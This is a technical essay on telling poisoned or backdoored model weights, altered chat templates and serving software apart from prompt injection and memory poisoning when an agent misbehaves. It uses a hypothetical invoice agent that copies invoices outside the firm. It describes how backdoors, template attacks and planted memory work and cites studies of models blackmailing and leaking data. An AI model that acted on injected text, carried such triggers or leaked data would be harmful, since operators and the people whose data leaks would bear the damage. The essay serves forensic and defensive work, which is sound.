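# Telling Poisoned Model Weights from Prompt Injection When an AI Agent's Behaviour Changes

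## What determines an agent's behaviour, and what can change it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. The program sends the model a text, runs any tool call in the reply, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. It repeats this loop until the task ends. The American standards body NIST (2025) describes agents in much the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It explains that agents pose a greater risk because the model's output triggers tool calls, so an attacker who steers the output may be able to run code or steal data.

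When a deployed agent starts to behave differently, someone may have corrupted the model's weights during training or altered them later. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the input, determine the probabilities of the model's output. The cause may also be text from outside, such as a line in an email that the model treated as an instruction. Both can produce the same misconduct, but they need different repairs, because deleting the email won't fix the weights and a new model may still follow the instruction in the email.

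### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical case, a wholesale firm runs an accounts agent, called the invoice agent here. It opens the messages in a shared mailbox, compares each invoice with the purchase order, enters it in the ledger and emails it to the manager who has to approve it. Between November and the end of February, it handles about 3,000 invoices without incident. On 3 March, it starts sending copies of some invoices to an address outside the firm. Over nine working days, it copies 23 of the 412 invoices it processes. The case is plausible, since NIST gives forwarding emails to an attacker's inbox as one example of what planted text can cause.

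In November the operator, in this case the firm's IT team, downloaded a compressed copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). A volunteer had made the copy from the developer's release. At installation the team recorded the file's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do, and kept the model's answers to 200 test invoices. A hosting company runs the model and updates the software around it. The agent keeps dated notes on suppliers in its memory. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions for the agent, last changed in January, as far as the IT team knows. Full transcripts go back thirty days.

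The operator does not know whether the volunteer's copy is faithful, what went into the developer's training data, or what the hosting company changed in February. Anyone can write to the mailbox, and the operator also does not know whether some supplier's document contained text that no human reader noticed.

### A formula for an agent's actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. The software then turns these scores into probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching the theft of weights through a model's own replies, gives the standard rule:

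pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. When T is near zero, almost all the probability falls on the highest-scoring token, and a larger T spreads it more evenly. The software uses a pseudorandom number to pick one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A tool call is a string of tokens like any other, so it too has a probability: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For an agent's action a, this comes to

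a ~ P(a | θ, S, c)

The software draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the weights θ, the serving stack S and the context c. The serving stack is all the software between the weights and the user, including its settings. The context is everything the model reads in a run: the system prompt, user request, memory, retrieved documents and tool results. After each action, the program adds the action and its result to c, so an email the agent opens in step two is still in the context when the model writes an address line in step seven.

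Chance cannot explain the change in the invoice agent's behaviour. The agent copied 23 of 412 invoices, or 5.6%. At that rate it would have copied about 167 of the first 3,000, but the sent-mail folder contains no copies from that period. Something in the weights, the serving stack or the incoming contexts must have changed.

### Who can change each part, and how long a change lasts

Developers change the weights whenever they train a model, and anyone who gains control of the training data or the finished file can change them too. Model-level poisoning is a harmful change to the weights, however it was made. It can come through training data. NIST notes that publishers of web datasets often supply only a list of addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Poisoning can also come from editing the weights directly. A direct edit made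 after the developer has released the model is a post-release alteration, and a redistributor, a hosting company or an intruder might have made it.

Such an edit can be small and quick. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters in 332 seconds, after which a chosen input made the model produce a chosen short marker. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model still ranked the same token first at every position he evaluated. Eight prompts are very few, and printing a marker is much simpler than operating a mailbox, as Tanveer points out. But the experiment shows that an attacker may need to change very little of a file.

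He inserted a backdoor, which is behaviour that is trained or edited into a model and appears only under a certain condition. The trigger is the string, topic or situation that activates it, and the payload is the harmful action that follows. In the invoice agent, the trigger might be a particular supplier's name and the payload might be the extra email. A change to the weights affects every session that uses them and lasts until someone replaces or retrains them. Retraining may not remove a backdoor, since NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further training by later users and additional safety training.

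The serving stack includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights; the inference code and its settings; and the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the token string the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced only the chat template and left the weights unchanged. Their template inserted hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other questions. An investigator who compared only the weights would have missed the change.

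The template and weights often come in one file, in which case the alteration survives a restart. As Fogel and colleagues explain, developers mostly publish full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that people deploy. The invoice agent got its model this way. Hosting creates further openings for attack. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that a server ran the right computation, lists compromised serving nodes, malicious fine-tuning and code injected into the inference software. Such a change lasts until someone restores the component.

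The context is the part that most people can change. The operator writes the system prompt, users write requests, and strangers write the emails, web pages and documents that the agent opens. Prompt injection is text placed in the context that makes the model act against the intent of its operator or user. According to NIST, it works because data and instructions arrive in the same channel. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for instance a clerk who types an instruction that overrides the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document or a tool result, and the user is often the victim.

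Most injected text affects only the runs that load it. A persistent injection lasts longer because the agent or its software saves the text in memory or a document store, and later sessions load it again. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, put single documents written in the style of a company policy into the shared store of a three-agent system and simulated twenty sessions. Their safety measure fell to 19.3% of its starting value within five sessions and stayed there, without anyone sending the text again. The paper also cites a Microsoft finding that 31 companies were planting text in the memories of AI assistants, so the practice is not limited to experiments.

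Papers in this field use terms inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) uses "backdoor attacks on LLM agents" as another name for indirect prompt injection, although these attacks don't change the weights. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey, classifies the poisoning of retrieved documents and of agent memory as "model compromise". "Memory" can mean the large learned lookup tables in some recent models, which are weights, or stored text such as the invoice agent's notes on suppliers, which is context.

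### Causes that need no attacker

Neither poisoning nor injection need be involved. A third group of causes contains everything that can change an agent's conduct without an attack:

- Ordinary model updates. Cloud providers may put a new checkpoint or a fine-tuned variant behind an unchanged model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), an essay on randomness in model outputs, points out.
- Edited system prompts. Suppose a colleague in finance added a line in late February asking the agent to copy the external auditor on large invoices, and told no one in IT. The "outside address" would then be the auditor's.
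- Serving faults. Bugs, wrong sampling settings and heavier compression all alter outputs.
- Misbehaviour that nobody planted. Ahad and colleagues point to experiments by Lynch and others, in which models in simulated companies blackmailed people and leaked data although no one had trained them to. They also cite two studies in which safety declined merely because harmless memories piled up.

Serving faults are hard to identify because the outputs of healthy systems vary too. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the result. *Vosti* (2026), a design for repeatable inference, describes how a server groups requests as they arrive and how its low-level routines choose the order of additions by the shape of the data. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a way to verify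 a provider's outputs, explains that this harmless noise makes real errors and tampering hard to recognise. Rounding is unlikely to explain the invoice agent's behaviour, though. It might change a close choice between two words, but it would hardly produce the same unfamiliar address 23 times.

### Four meanings of "the weights are ruled out"

An investigator who reports that the weights are ruled out may mean any of four things:

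- Unchanged: the weights in service during the incident are the ones that were in service while the agent still behaved normally.
- Authentic: the weights in service match the developer's release.
- Clean at source: the developer's release contains no backdoor.
- Not the cause: the weights did not cause this event.

Weights can be unchanged, authentic or clean at source, and none of these properties implies another without further assumptions. Suppose the firm has served the volunteer's compressed file since November, and the developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The weights are unchanged, but they are not authentic, because compression altered the numbers, and the release was not clean at source.

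Or suppose that on the night of 2 March the hosting company replaced the file with the developer's own latest release, which contains a backdoor. The weights are then authentic, but they are neither unchanged nor clean at source. If instead an intruder edited the served file that night and the developer's release was clean, the weights are clean at source, but this offers little reassurance because the weights in service are neither unchanged nor authentic.

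One of these claims can imply another when combined with further facts. Weights that matched the release at installation and have not changed since will match it today, and weights that match a clean release contain no backdoor. But each of those facts needs its own evidence. Tanveer stresses that a matching checksum establishes that a file equals the one somebody expected, but this does not show that the file behaves well.

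Whether the weights caused the event is a question about what happened on 3 March, not about the file. A model can contain a backdoor whose trigger never appeared, while instructions in an email caused the harm. A model can also be unchanged, authentic and free of poisoning at its source, and still send invoices to the wrong place because of a tendency that nobody planted.

By the formula, every action depends on both weights and context, and models differ in how readily they follow injected text. When Lupinacci and colleagues tested eighteen models, 94.4% were vulnerable to direct injection and 83.3% to instructions in a retrieved document. A more resistant model might have ignored the email that misled the invoice agent, so in a loose sense the agent's weights contributed. It is more useful to ask whether a clean copy of the same model, with the same serving stack and context, would have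 copied the invoice about as often. If so, the event needed no harmful change in the weights. The model's ordinary tendencies remain a possible cause until someone shows that the copying stops without the suspect text.

### Why a sudden change may have an old cause

Checking what else changed on the day the invoice agent's behaviour changed is useful, but finding nothing does not rule out earlier poisoning. A backdoor may have been in the weights since the developer trained them, and its trigger may have first appeared in the agent's input on 3 March, in the name of a new supplier or the wording of a new invoice form. In that case, θ in the formula stayed the same and c contained something new. An attacker could even send the trigger by email, so that altered weights and outside text together cause the change.

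A backdoor can give an operator almost nothing to notice until its trigger appears. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, so that a trigger would switch off its refusals. They then tested it with harmful requests from two standard test sets. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded on 47.8% of the requests in one set and 64.0% in the other. Without it, the figures were 0.9% and 0.0%. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) calls a conditional policy in the weights indistinguishable from any other capability until the triggering context appears. That seems right for someone who can only observe the model's behaviour, but it is too strong for someone who also has a trusted copy, because comparing the two files can reveal altered weights before the trigger appears.

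Stored text can also have a delayed effect. In the opening scenario of Ahad and colleagues' paper, someone uploaded the harmful document three months before the compliance team noticed anything. For the invoice agent, all the conditions for copying were first met on 3 March, and the last of these may have been harmless in itself.

### Which repair each cause would need

| Cause of the copied invoices | Repair | Repair that would fail |
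|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Switch to another model, or to a release that the developer has cleaned | A fresh download of the same release |
| Post-release alteration of the weights | Install an authentic copy and close the attacker's access | Deleting emails or memory entries |
| Altered chat template or other serving software | Restore that component | Retraining the weights and keeping the template |
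| Injection in a single email | Remove the email; limit what the agent may do after reading mail from strangers | Replacing the model file with an identical one |
| Persistent injection in memory | Delete the entry and any copies of it; check how it got in | Deleting only the original email |
| Ordinary model update | Return to the earlier version, or test and adjust the new one | Searching the mailbox for an attacker |
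| Edited system prompt | Correct the prompt | Replacing the model |
| Serving fault | Correct the bug or the setting | Rewriting the system prompt |
| Misbehaviour that nobody planted | Change the model or its training; narrow the agent's permissions | Restoring the same weights from a backup |

A wrong repair can appear to work for a while. In the scenario from Ahad and colleagues, the company retrains its model and the violation stops. The violation returns one reporting cycle later because the document is still in the store, and the company retrains the model again.

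The invoice agent's operator can stop the harm before finding the cause. It can block outgoing mail to unknown addresses today, in line with NIST's advice that designers should assume a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. Before it replaces or deletes anything else, it should copy the model file, the serving configuration, the memory store and the transcripts, because most of the repairs in the table would overwrite evidence.

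## Why logs and outputs alone do not identify the cause

The transcripts the IT team copied contain the same series of tool calls for each of the 23 invoices. The agent opened an email, looked up its notes on the supplier, entered the invoice in the ledger, wrote to the manager and then wrote to the outside address. A backdoor triggered by the supplier's name could have produced this series, but so could a hidden line in the email or a note that someone planted in the agent's memory in February.

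Companies already use software to identify the source of a failure from such logs. Ahad and colleagues tested three such methods on failures they had caused deliberately. They found that an attack through memory leaves records that look like a fault in the model, so the organisation repairs the model while the attack remains in place. They coined the term "Misattribution Gap" for this problem.

### Sixty-four failures with a known cause

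Their three-agent system produces a business report. One agent retrieves company policies, the next summarises the obligations in them, and the last writes the report. Each receives the three texts in the shared store that best match its query. They added a planted document to 90 ordinary ones, and it led the agents to include a forbidden identifier, such as a customer or patient number. They ran every case with and without the planted document. With their main model, gpt-oss-20b, it raised the share of outputs containing the identifier by an average of 69 percentage points.

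Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the attribution methods in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. In each method, a language model reads a log and predicts which agent and which step caused the failure. One method presents the whole log at once, another goes through it step by step, and a third repeatedly halves the log in a binary search to locate the error. On ordinary failures, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

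Ahad and colleagues applied all three to 64 harmful cases, every one of them caused by the planted document:

| Method | Verdicts on the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Binary search | "Model misalignment" 64 times |
| Whole log at once | "Memory" 32 times, "model" 32 times |
| Step by step | "Memory ambiguous" 64 times |

"Model misalignment" here means a harmful tendency that training left in the weights. The paper's abstract mentions only the binary-search result and presents it as the verdict of "the attribution system". The scoring is also harsh on the step-by-step method, which gets zero for answering "ambiguous" every time. If the logs don't contain the answer, as the paper later argues, "ambiguous" is the correct verdict.

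A bigger problem is that the test has no control cases in which a misaligned model was the cause, so it cannot show whether the methods respond to the cause at all. A program that printed "model" for every log would match the binary search's score here and get a perfect score on 64 cases of real misalignment. A coin toss would score about as well as the method that split 32 to 32.

The paper reports a p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²², the probability of getting 64 wrong answers in a row if each had a 53.5% chance of being right (0.465 to the power of 64). This p-value adds little, because Zhang and colleagues obtained the 53.5% on a different question, which agent was responsible, and did not design their methods to choose between memory and model. The experiment also does not cover the newer method in *ASCon* (2026) or the others that *ASCon* cites, some of which turn a log into a graph of causes.

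At least one published method always gives the same wrong diagnosis when the cause is a plausible document in the agent's memory. A company that acted on that diagnosis would retrain a model whose weights were sound.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model cannot solve this problem. They compare two systems. The first has a sound model and a harmful document in its shared memory. The second has clean memory, but someone has trained one or more of its agents to include the forbidden identifier. They claim that the second system could produce any series of session logs that the first produces. The argument in the paper's appendix has four premises.

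It defines a session log as the texts that each agent retrieved, each agent's output, the final report, and the verdicts of safety classifiers, which are programs that screen text for harm. Many companies record less than this.

The proof next replaces the harmful document in the misaligned system with a harmless filler text. It assumes that the agents will retrieve the filler just as often because its embedding (the list of numbers by which the store compares texts) has the same length as the original's. This doesn't follow, because the store ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and two embeddings of equal length can point in very different directions. The proof is easily repaired by assuming instead that the filler ranks as high as the original.

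The proof then assumes that training can give the misaligned agents exactly the rate of violations that the document caused. This is plausible for the rate alone, but identical logs require much more, because whole outputs and any logged reasoning must also match. gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its reasoning in 59 of the 65 cases where it broke the rule. To match those logs, its misaligned counterpart would have to cite a policy that the store doesn't contain.

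The proof fails as written at its last premise, which is that no field of the log distinguishes the harmful document from the filler, since the document reads like genuine policy and every classifier passes it. The retrieved text is itself a field of the log, and it differs between the two logs. One contains a policy that leads agents to include customer numbers, and the other contains a text that does not. The four classifiers also disagreed. Two never flagged a planted document or the resulting report, but the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports.

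If a log records only outputs and classifier verdicts, a sound model with a harmful document in its memory and a misaligned model with clean memory can leave the same log. Recording retrieved text doesn't always settle the cause either. Suppose both systems retrieve the harmful document, but the misaligned model would have broken the rule without it. The two logs can then match word for word, even though the document had no effect on the misaligned model. So if the IT team finds a suspicious line in an email that the invoice agent read, the team still has to show that this line caused the copying.

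Neither claim applies to an investigator who can change the memory and run the agent again. Removing the document stops the violations in the poisoned system but not in the misaligned one. Counterfactual Composition Testing, the paper's method for finding the harmful entry, relies on this difference.

The paper nevertheless concludes that red-teaming, activation analysis and retraining cannot tell the two systems apart. This is wrong for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour with test inputs. A red team could give both models the reporting task with a clean store. The misaligned model would break the rule at its trained rate, and the sound one would rarely break it. The experimenters' own runs without the document are this kind of test. They excluded five further cases because gpt-oss-20b included the identifier even without the document.

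A table in the paper supports the same conclusion, listing misalignment from training as detectable by a model audit and poisoned memory as undetectable. If that is right, the audit result distinguishes the two. However, a clean result is weaker evidence than a violation, because a red team can miss a backdoor if it never tries the trigger.

Activation analysis studies the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. The proof's definition of the log excludes these numbers, and the experiments did not examine them, so it is still unknown whether they would reveal the cause. The paper is right on the narrower point that a team that examines only the model will not find the document.

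### A context that acts like a change of weights

Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, gives firmer support to the idea that altered weights could imitate a passage in the context. Each block of a transformer consists mainly of an attention layer, which gathers information from the other tokens, and a feedforward network, which starts by multiplying the result by a weight matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that one can remove a passage from the context and still get the same output by changing W.

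Let a be the attention layer's output at some token without the passage, and a + d its output with the passage. The change of weights that makes up for removing the passage is

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the new matrix by a gives (W + ΔW) a = W a + W d = W (a + d), which is what the rest of the network would have received with the passage in place. The formula works whenever a is not zero, and it gives the smallest change to W that produces this result, measured by the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

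Suppose each quantity is a single number, with W = 4, a = 2 and d = 1. With the passage, the result is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, so the altered weight gives the same result without the passage, (4 + 2) × 2 = 12. The required change depends on the token. At a token where a = 1 and d = 2, the result with the passage is still 12, but ΔW = 4 × 2 × 1 / 1 = 8.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple regression problems. The two computations differed by about one millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the basic result to all token positions and to later blocks, and also tested it on regression tasks. Neither group tested a large language model, but the identity is algebraic and does not depend on the network's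 size.

For the invoice agent, the theorem means that a suitable change of weights could reproduce the effect of a hidden line in an email on any one token of the outside address. But a poisoned model file contains one fixed set of weights, which has to work for every token of every invoice. Dherin and colleagues take their result to suggest that, in general, no single fixed change can exactly reproduce a context's effect. They found a fixed change that came close by fitting it to up to 100 inputs, but only in a one-layer transformer on regression problems. These results do not show that a poisoned model could imitate an injected one across all 412 invoices. The theorem also does not indicate how likely it is that anyone made such a change.

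### Weighing evidence by odds

The theorems above concern what could happen. An investigator has to judge which cause is more probable given the evidence, and the standard rule for this is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one cause divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first cause by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

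Suppose the IT team starts with odds of 4 to 1 for injection over altered weights, because anyone can write to the mailbox and few people could have changed the model. It then finds a log entry for 3 March showing that the agent looked up the supplier's notes and afterwards sent the extra email. The agent looks up the notes for nearly every invoice under either cause, so the entry isn't evidence of a planted note. If the probability of the entry is 0.95 under injection and 0.95 under altered weights, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Finding the same entry for the other 22 invoices doesn't change the odds either, because each entry multiplies them by 1.

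Now suppose the team searches the transcripts for the outside address. An injection usually has to supply the address, so under injection the probability of finding it in something the agent read beforehand might be 0.9. A backdoor can carry the address in the weights, so under altered weights the probability might be 0.05. Finding the address would then multiply the odds by 18, bringing them to 72 to 1 in favour of injection. Not finding it would multiply them by 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11, leaving odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of altered weights.

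These figures are guesses, and another team might choose different ones, but writing them down shows where investigators disagree. The odds also compare only the two causes in the ratio. If a colleague in finance told the agent to copy the auditor, both explanations are wrong, even if the odds strongly favour one of them.

The same rule applies to an attribution tool's verdict. Binary search returned "model misalignment" in all 64 memory cases, so the probability of that verdict when memory is at fault is close to 1. The missing controls would have measured its probability when the model is at fault, but that cannot exceed 1. In cases like these, the verdict can therefore hardly raise the odds that the model is the cause.

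### A log signature and its retraction

A detector for memory attacks, first released in June 2026, shows how easily a real pattern in the logs can mislead. It used only the names and order of an agent's tool calls, and its main feature was a retrieval from memory followed by an outgoing email. In the attacks studied, the attacker's address was stored in memory, so the agent had to retrieve it before it could send anything there. All 289 successful attacks of this type followed this pattern. According to the first version, such logs could distinguish attacks through memory from prompt injection by other routes.

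The detector scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, on 2,520 sessions with nine models. Every session contained a poisoned memory, so the score measures how well the detector tells successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary work. When its developer tested it on harmless tasks with thirteen models, the false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. An agent that looks something up and then writes an email about it leaves the same pattern as a successful attack, and the invoice agent does this routinely.

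Even if the pattern appears in every attack, a false-positive rate of 24.7% gives a likelihood ratio of only about 4 (1 / 0.247), and a rate of 57.6% gives less than 2. If one session in a hundred is an attack, then at the lower rate, seeing the pattern raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to about 4:99. The developer estimates that at most 3.85% of alarms would be real in this situation.

A later version withdrew the recommendation to use the detector on its own, as well as an earlier suggestion to use the pattern as a first filter before a check on recipients. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in one test, and it would also flag the invoice agent's copies to the auditor.

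The claim about separating memory attacks from other injections was also dropped. A log of tool names shows that the agent retrieved something, but not what it retrieved or whether it used the result. Some successful attacks showed the pattern even though the agent had retrieved only an irrelevant decoy and the harmful text had reached it by another route.

The absence of the pattern is also hard to interpret. Some agent software inserts stored notes into the context automatically, without a tool call, so the log shows no retrieval. One model in the study still leaked data after the experimenters removed its retrieval tool, and the detector missed 31 of its 40 successful attacks. To use its logs at all, the IT team needs the full text that the model received, including anything the software added.

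### Four rules of thumb

Investigators often fall back on simpler signs. Each has some value, but usually for a different comparison from the one people use it for.

Misbehaviour that persists across sessions can come from a prompt injection as well as from altered weights. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one crafted email plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, where it stays inactive until the user brings up a sensitive topic such as finance. Persistence is therefore evidence against an injection that was never saved, but it barely helps distinguish altered weights from poisoned memory. Even an unsaved injection can recur if the email carrying it stays in the mailbox and the agent keeps opening it, which could explain the invoice agent's nine working days of misbehaviour.

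When many users see the same fault, the model they share is an obvious possible cause, but they may also share a document store, a system prompt or a chat template. Investigators therefore need to compare which components the affected users have in common and which they don't. If the hosting company's other customers run the same model file on unrelated documents and also find copies going to strange addresses, the cause is more likely to be the weights or the serving software. If several different models misbehave in the same way while reading from one store, the cause is more likely to be the context. In the experiments by Ahad and colleagues, planted documents raised violations in five models from five developers, by between 51 and 69 percentage points on average. Five separate developers are unlikely to have trained in the same violation by accident. The invoice agent is a single installation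 with one mailbox, so the IT team can make this comparison only if other customers cooperate.

A sudden change in behaviour can come from a new injection or update, or from an old backdoor or stored text that starts to act on a particular day. A sharp start on 3 March is about equally likely under all of these, so the likelihood ratios between them stay near 1. It is evidence against slow causes, such as a gradual build-up of harmless memories. In runs by Ahad and colleagues without a planted document, safety did not decline over twenty sessions, whereas a planted document had its full effect within five.

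Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes cite a document as the reason for the action. That reasoning is also model output, and it may not describe what caused the action. A backdoored model might cite a policy that happened to be in its context, or learn from its poisoned training data to invent one. The 59 citations in 65 cases give a 0.91 probability of a citation when a document is the cause, at least for gpt-oss-20b and documents that read like policy. The experiment did not measure how often a backdoored model cites a document. A citation would multiply the odds of injection by 1.8 if a backdoored model cited a document half the time, and by 18 if it did so one time in twenty.

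A document can be the cause even if the agent doesn't cite it. In the other six cases, the agent included the identifier without mentioning the document that caused it to do so. If the invoice agent's reasoning on 3 March refers to a supplier's note, the IT team should check that the note exists and contains what the agent attributed to it. When the team reruns the agent, it should remove that note before any other text.

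## Checking the model files and the serving software

If the IT team has a trustworthy record to compare a file with, it can find out whether the file has been changed without interpreting any transcripts. Recorded checksums and digital signatures provide this record and are reliable for the files they cover. But people often leave out files that affect an agent's behaviour, and checking a file on disk does not show what happens in the server's memory afterwards.

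### Digests and signed manifests

A cryptographic digest is a checksum designed to detect deliberate tampering. The most common kind, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Simpler checksums catch copying errors, but an attacker can alter a file and then adjust a few more bytes until it matches the old checksum. The checksum that the invoice agent's team recorded in November was a SHA-256 digest.

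The expected digest also has to come from a trustworthy source. Someone who can replace a model on a download site can probably replace the digest printed next to it, so some developers sign their digests. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works in four steps:

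1. The developer's signing program computes the digest of every file in the release, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with a private key and stores the signature separately from the model files.
4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the digests of the files it has and compares them with the list.

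Some publishers use the signing service Sigstore, which doesn't require them to keep a long-lived key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that they log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. The user must still specify whose signature to expect. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, says in the OpenSSF podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. A valid signature from another account would prove only that its owner had signed the file.

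Fogel and colleagues built a verifier of this kind to detect BadEngram, their backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A large model is split into files called shards, and the signed manifest contains the digest of each one. Before the model is loaded, the verifier authenticates the manifest, recomputes the digests and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or changed. It accepted the original model and rejected the backdoored one, flagging exactly the six altered tensors (blocks of weights).

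A shard's digest can only show which file changed. Identifying the changed tensors requires a digest for each tensor or a clean copy for comparison. Fogel and colleagues also compared the clean and altered files tensor by tensor, and found the same six differences and identical metadata. Hashing only the model's large lookup table would have missed the attack, because they had altered the parameters that feed the table's values into the network, not the table itself.

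Digests detect such a change even when it barely affects ordinary use. On 100 harmless factual questions, the backdoored model scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap few users would notice. C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, makes the same point about hidden attacks that barely affect accuracy in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*.

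### What a match and a mismatch prove

A match proves that the covered files, when checked, were the ones the signer signed. It does not show that the training data were clean, that the signer was honest and still controlled the key, or that the server's memory holds the same weights as the file. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by corrupting a saved copy of the model. A signature added at the end of that run would still have been valid. Finding a backdoor that was present before signing requires searching the weights.

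Under the four meanings of "ruled out", a match with the November digest shows that the invoice agent's model file is unchanged since installation. A match with the developer's signed manifest would show that the file is authentic.

A digest mismatch proves that at least one byte differs, but the difference may be harmless. The developer may have issued a new version or corrected a description. A common compression program writes a folder path from the user's computer into the file, so two people can produce identical weights and still get different digests.

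### Files besides the weights

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) explains that operators commonly sign only some of the files in a release. Templates and metadata often stay outside the signature because people expect to edit them later. Signing the complete bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, would prevent the attack studied in that paper. For a language-model agent, the bundle should include at least these components:

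| Component | What a change could do | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Add a backdoor while the main weights stay the same | The digest of each adapter and the list of adapters in use |
| Tokenizer | Give the model different tokens for the same text | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text |
| Chat template | Insert hidden instructions | The template's text, line by line |
| Computation graph | Alter values inside the network | A digest of the full graph |
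| Compressed copy | Depart from the weights the developer signed | A fresh compression of the signed release |
| Inference code and settings | Load other files or alter inputs and outputs | Digests of the programs and a record of the settings |

The chat template is easy to overlook. Most compressed models circulate in the GGUF format. A digest of the whole GGUF file covers the template and the tokenizer data, but a comparison of the weight tensors does not. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, described earlier, passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. Their backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the template inserts a backdoor instruction into the system prompt.

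Reading the template is still practical. In April 2026, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. An investigator can compare a suspect template with the developer's version and the versions in other copies of the same model, then read the lines that differ.

The computation graph is the list of operations that a network performs on its weights and input. Some file formats, including ONNX, store it with the weights. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes a backdoor built in ONNX by adding operations that suppress the model's refusals when a trigger phrase appears, without retraining the model or changing its existing weights. On harmful test requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Responses took only 1.2% longer, or about 5 milliseconds.

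Hashing only the original weight tensors would not detect this attack, because it leaves them intact. A hash of everything in the release, including the graph, would change, so Schulz and colleagues are too broad in concluding that traditional model checksums are ineffective against it. They themselves recommend hashing or signing the full graph. The invoice agent's GGUF file contains no graph. The inference program builds it from a few architecture settings, so an attacker who wanted the same effect would alter that program, which the hosting company updated in February.

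### Compressed copies

A compressed copy is a new file, so the developer's signature on the full-precision weights does not cover it. The volunteer who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had planted a backdoor could sign the result just as validly. To connect a copy with the signed release, an investigator has to repeat the compression and compare the result with the copy.

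Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers disclose enough for others to reproduce their compressed model files. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained suitable files. By their more generous count, 148 made the source weights and any calibration data available. None fully recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression. By their strict standard, nobody could reproduce any of the 198 from the recorded information alone.

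The environment can affect the stored weights through rounding. For each small block of weights, the compression program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some builds compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others use two steps and round twice. Occasionally this tiny difference leads the program to choose another scale and store different weights. In one test, two untampered builds of the same model had perplexities of 10.750 and 10.744. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

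Exact reproduction often works once the missing details are known. Liu and Tsai rebuilt a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters from the published information on an ordinary x86 processor, and 260 of 335 tensors matched. The publisher had stored some tensors in other number formats without saying so on the model's page. Once Liu and Tsai read those formats from the file, all 335 matched. Across four Qwen models, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files on x86. The eighth came from an older version of the software and matched in none of the six configurations they tried. The calibration data must also come from the publisher, because recomputing them changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the smallest model.

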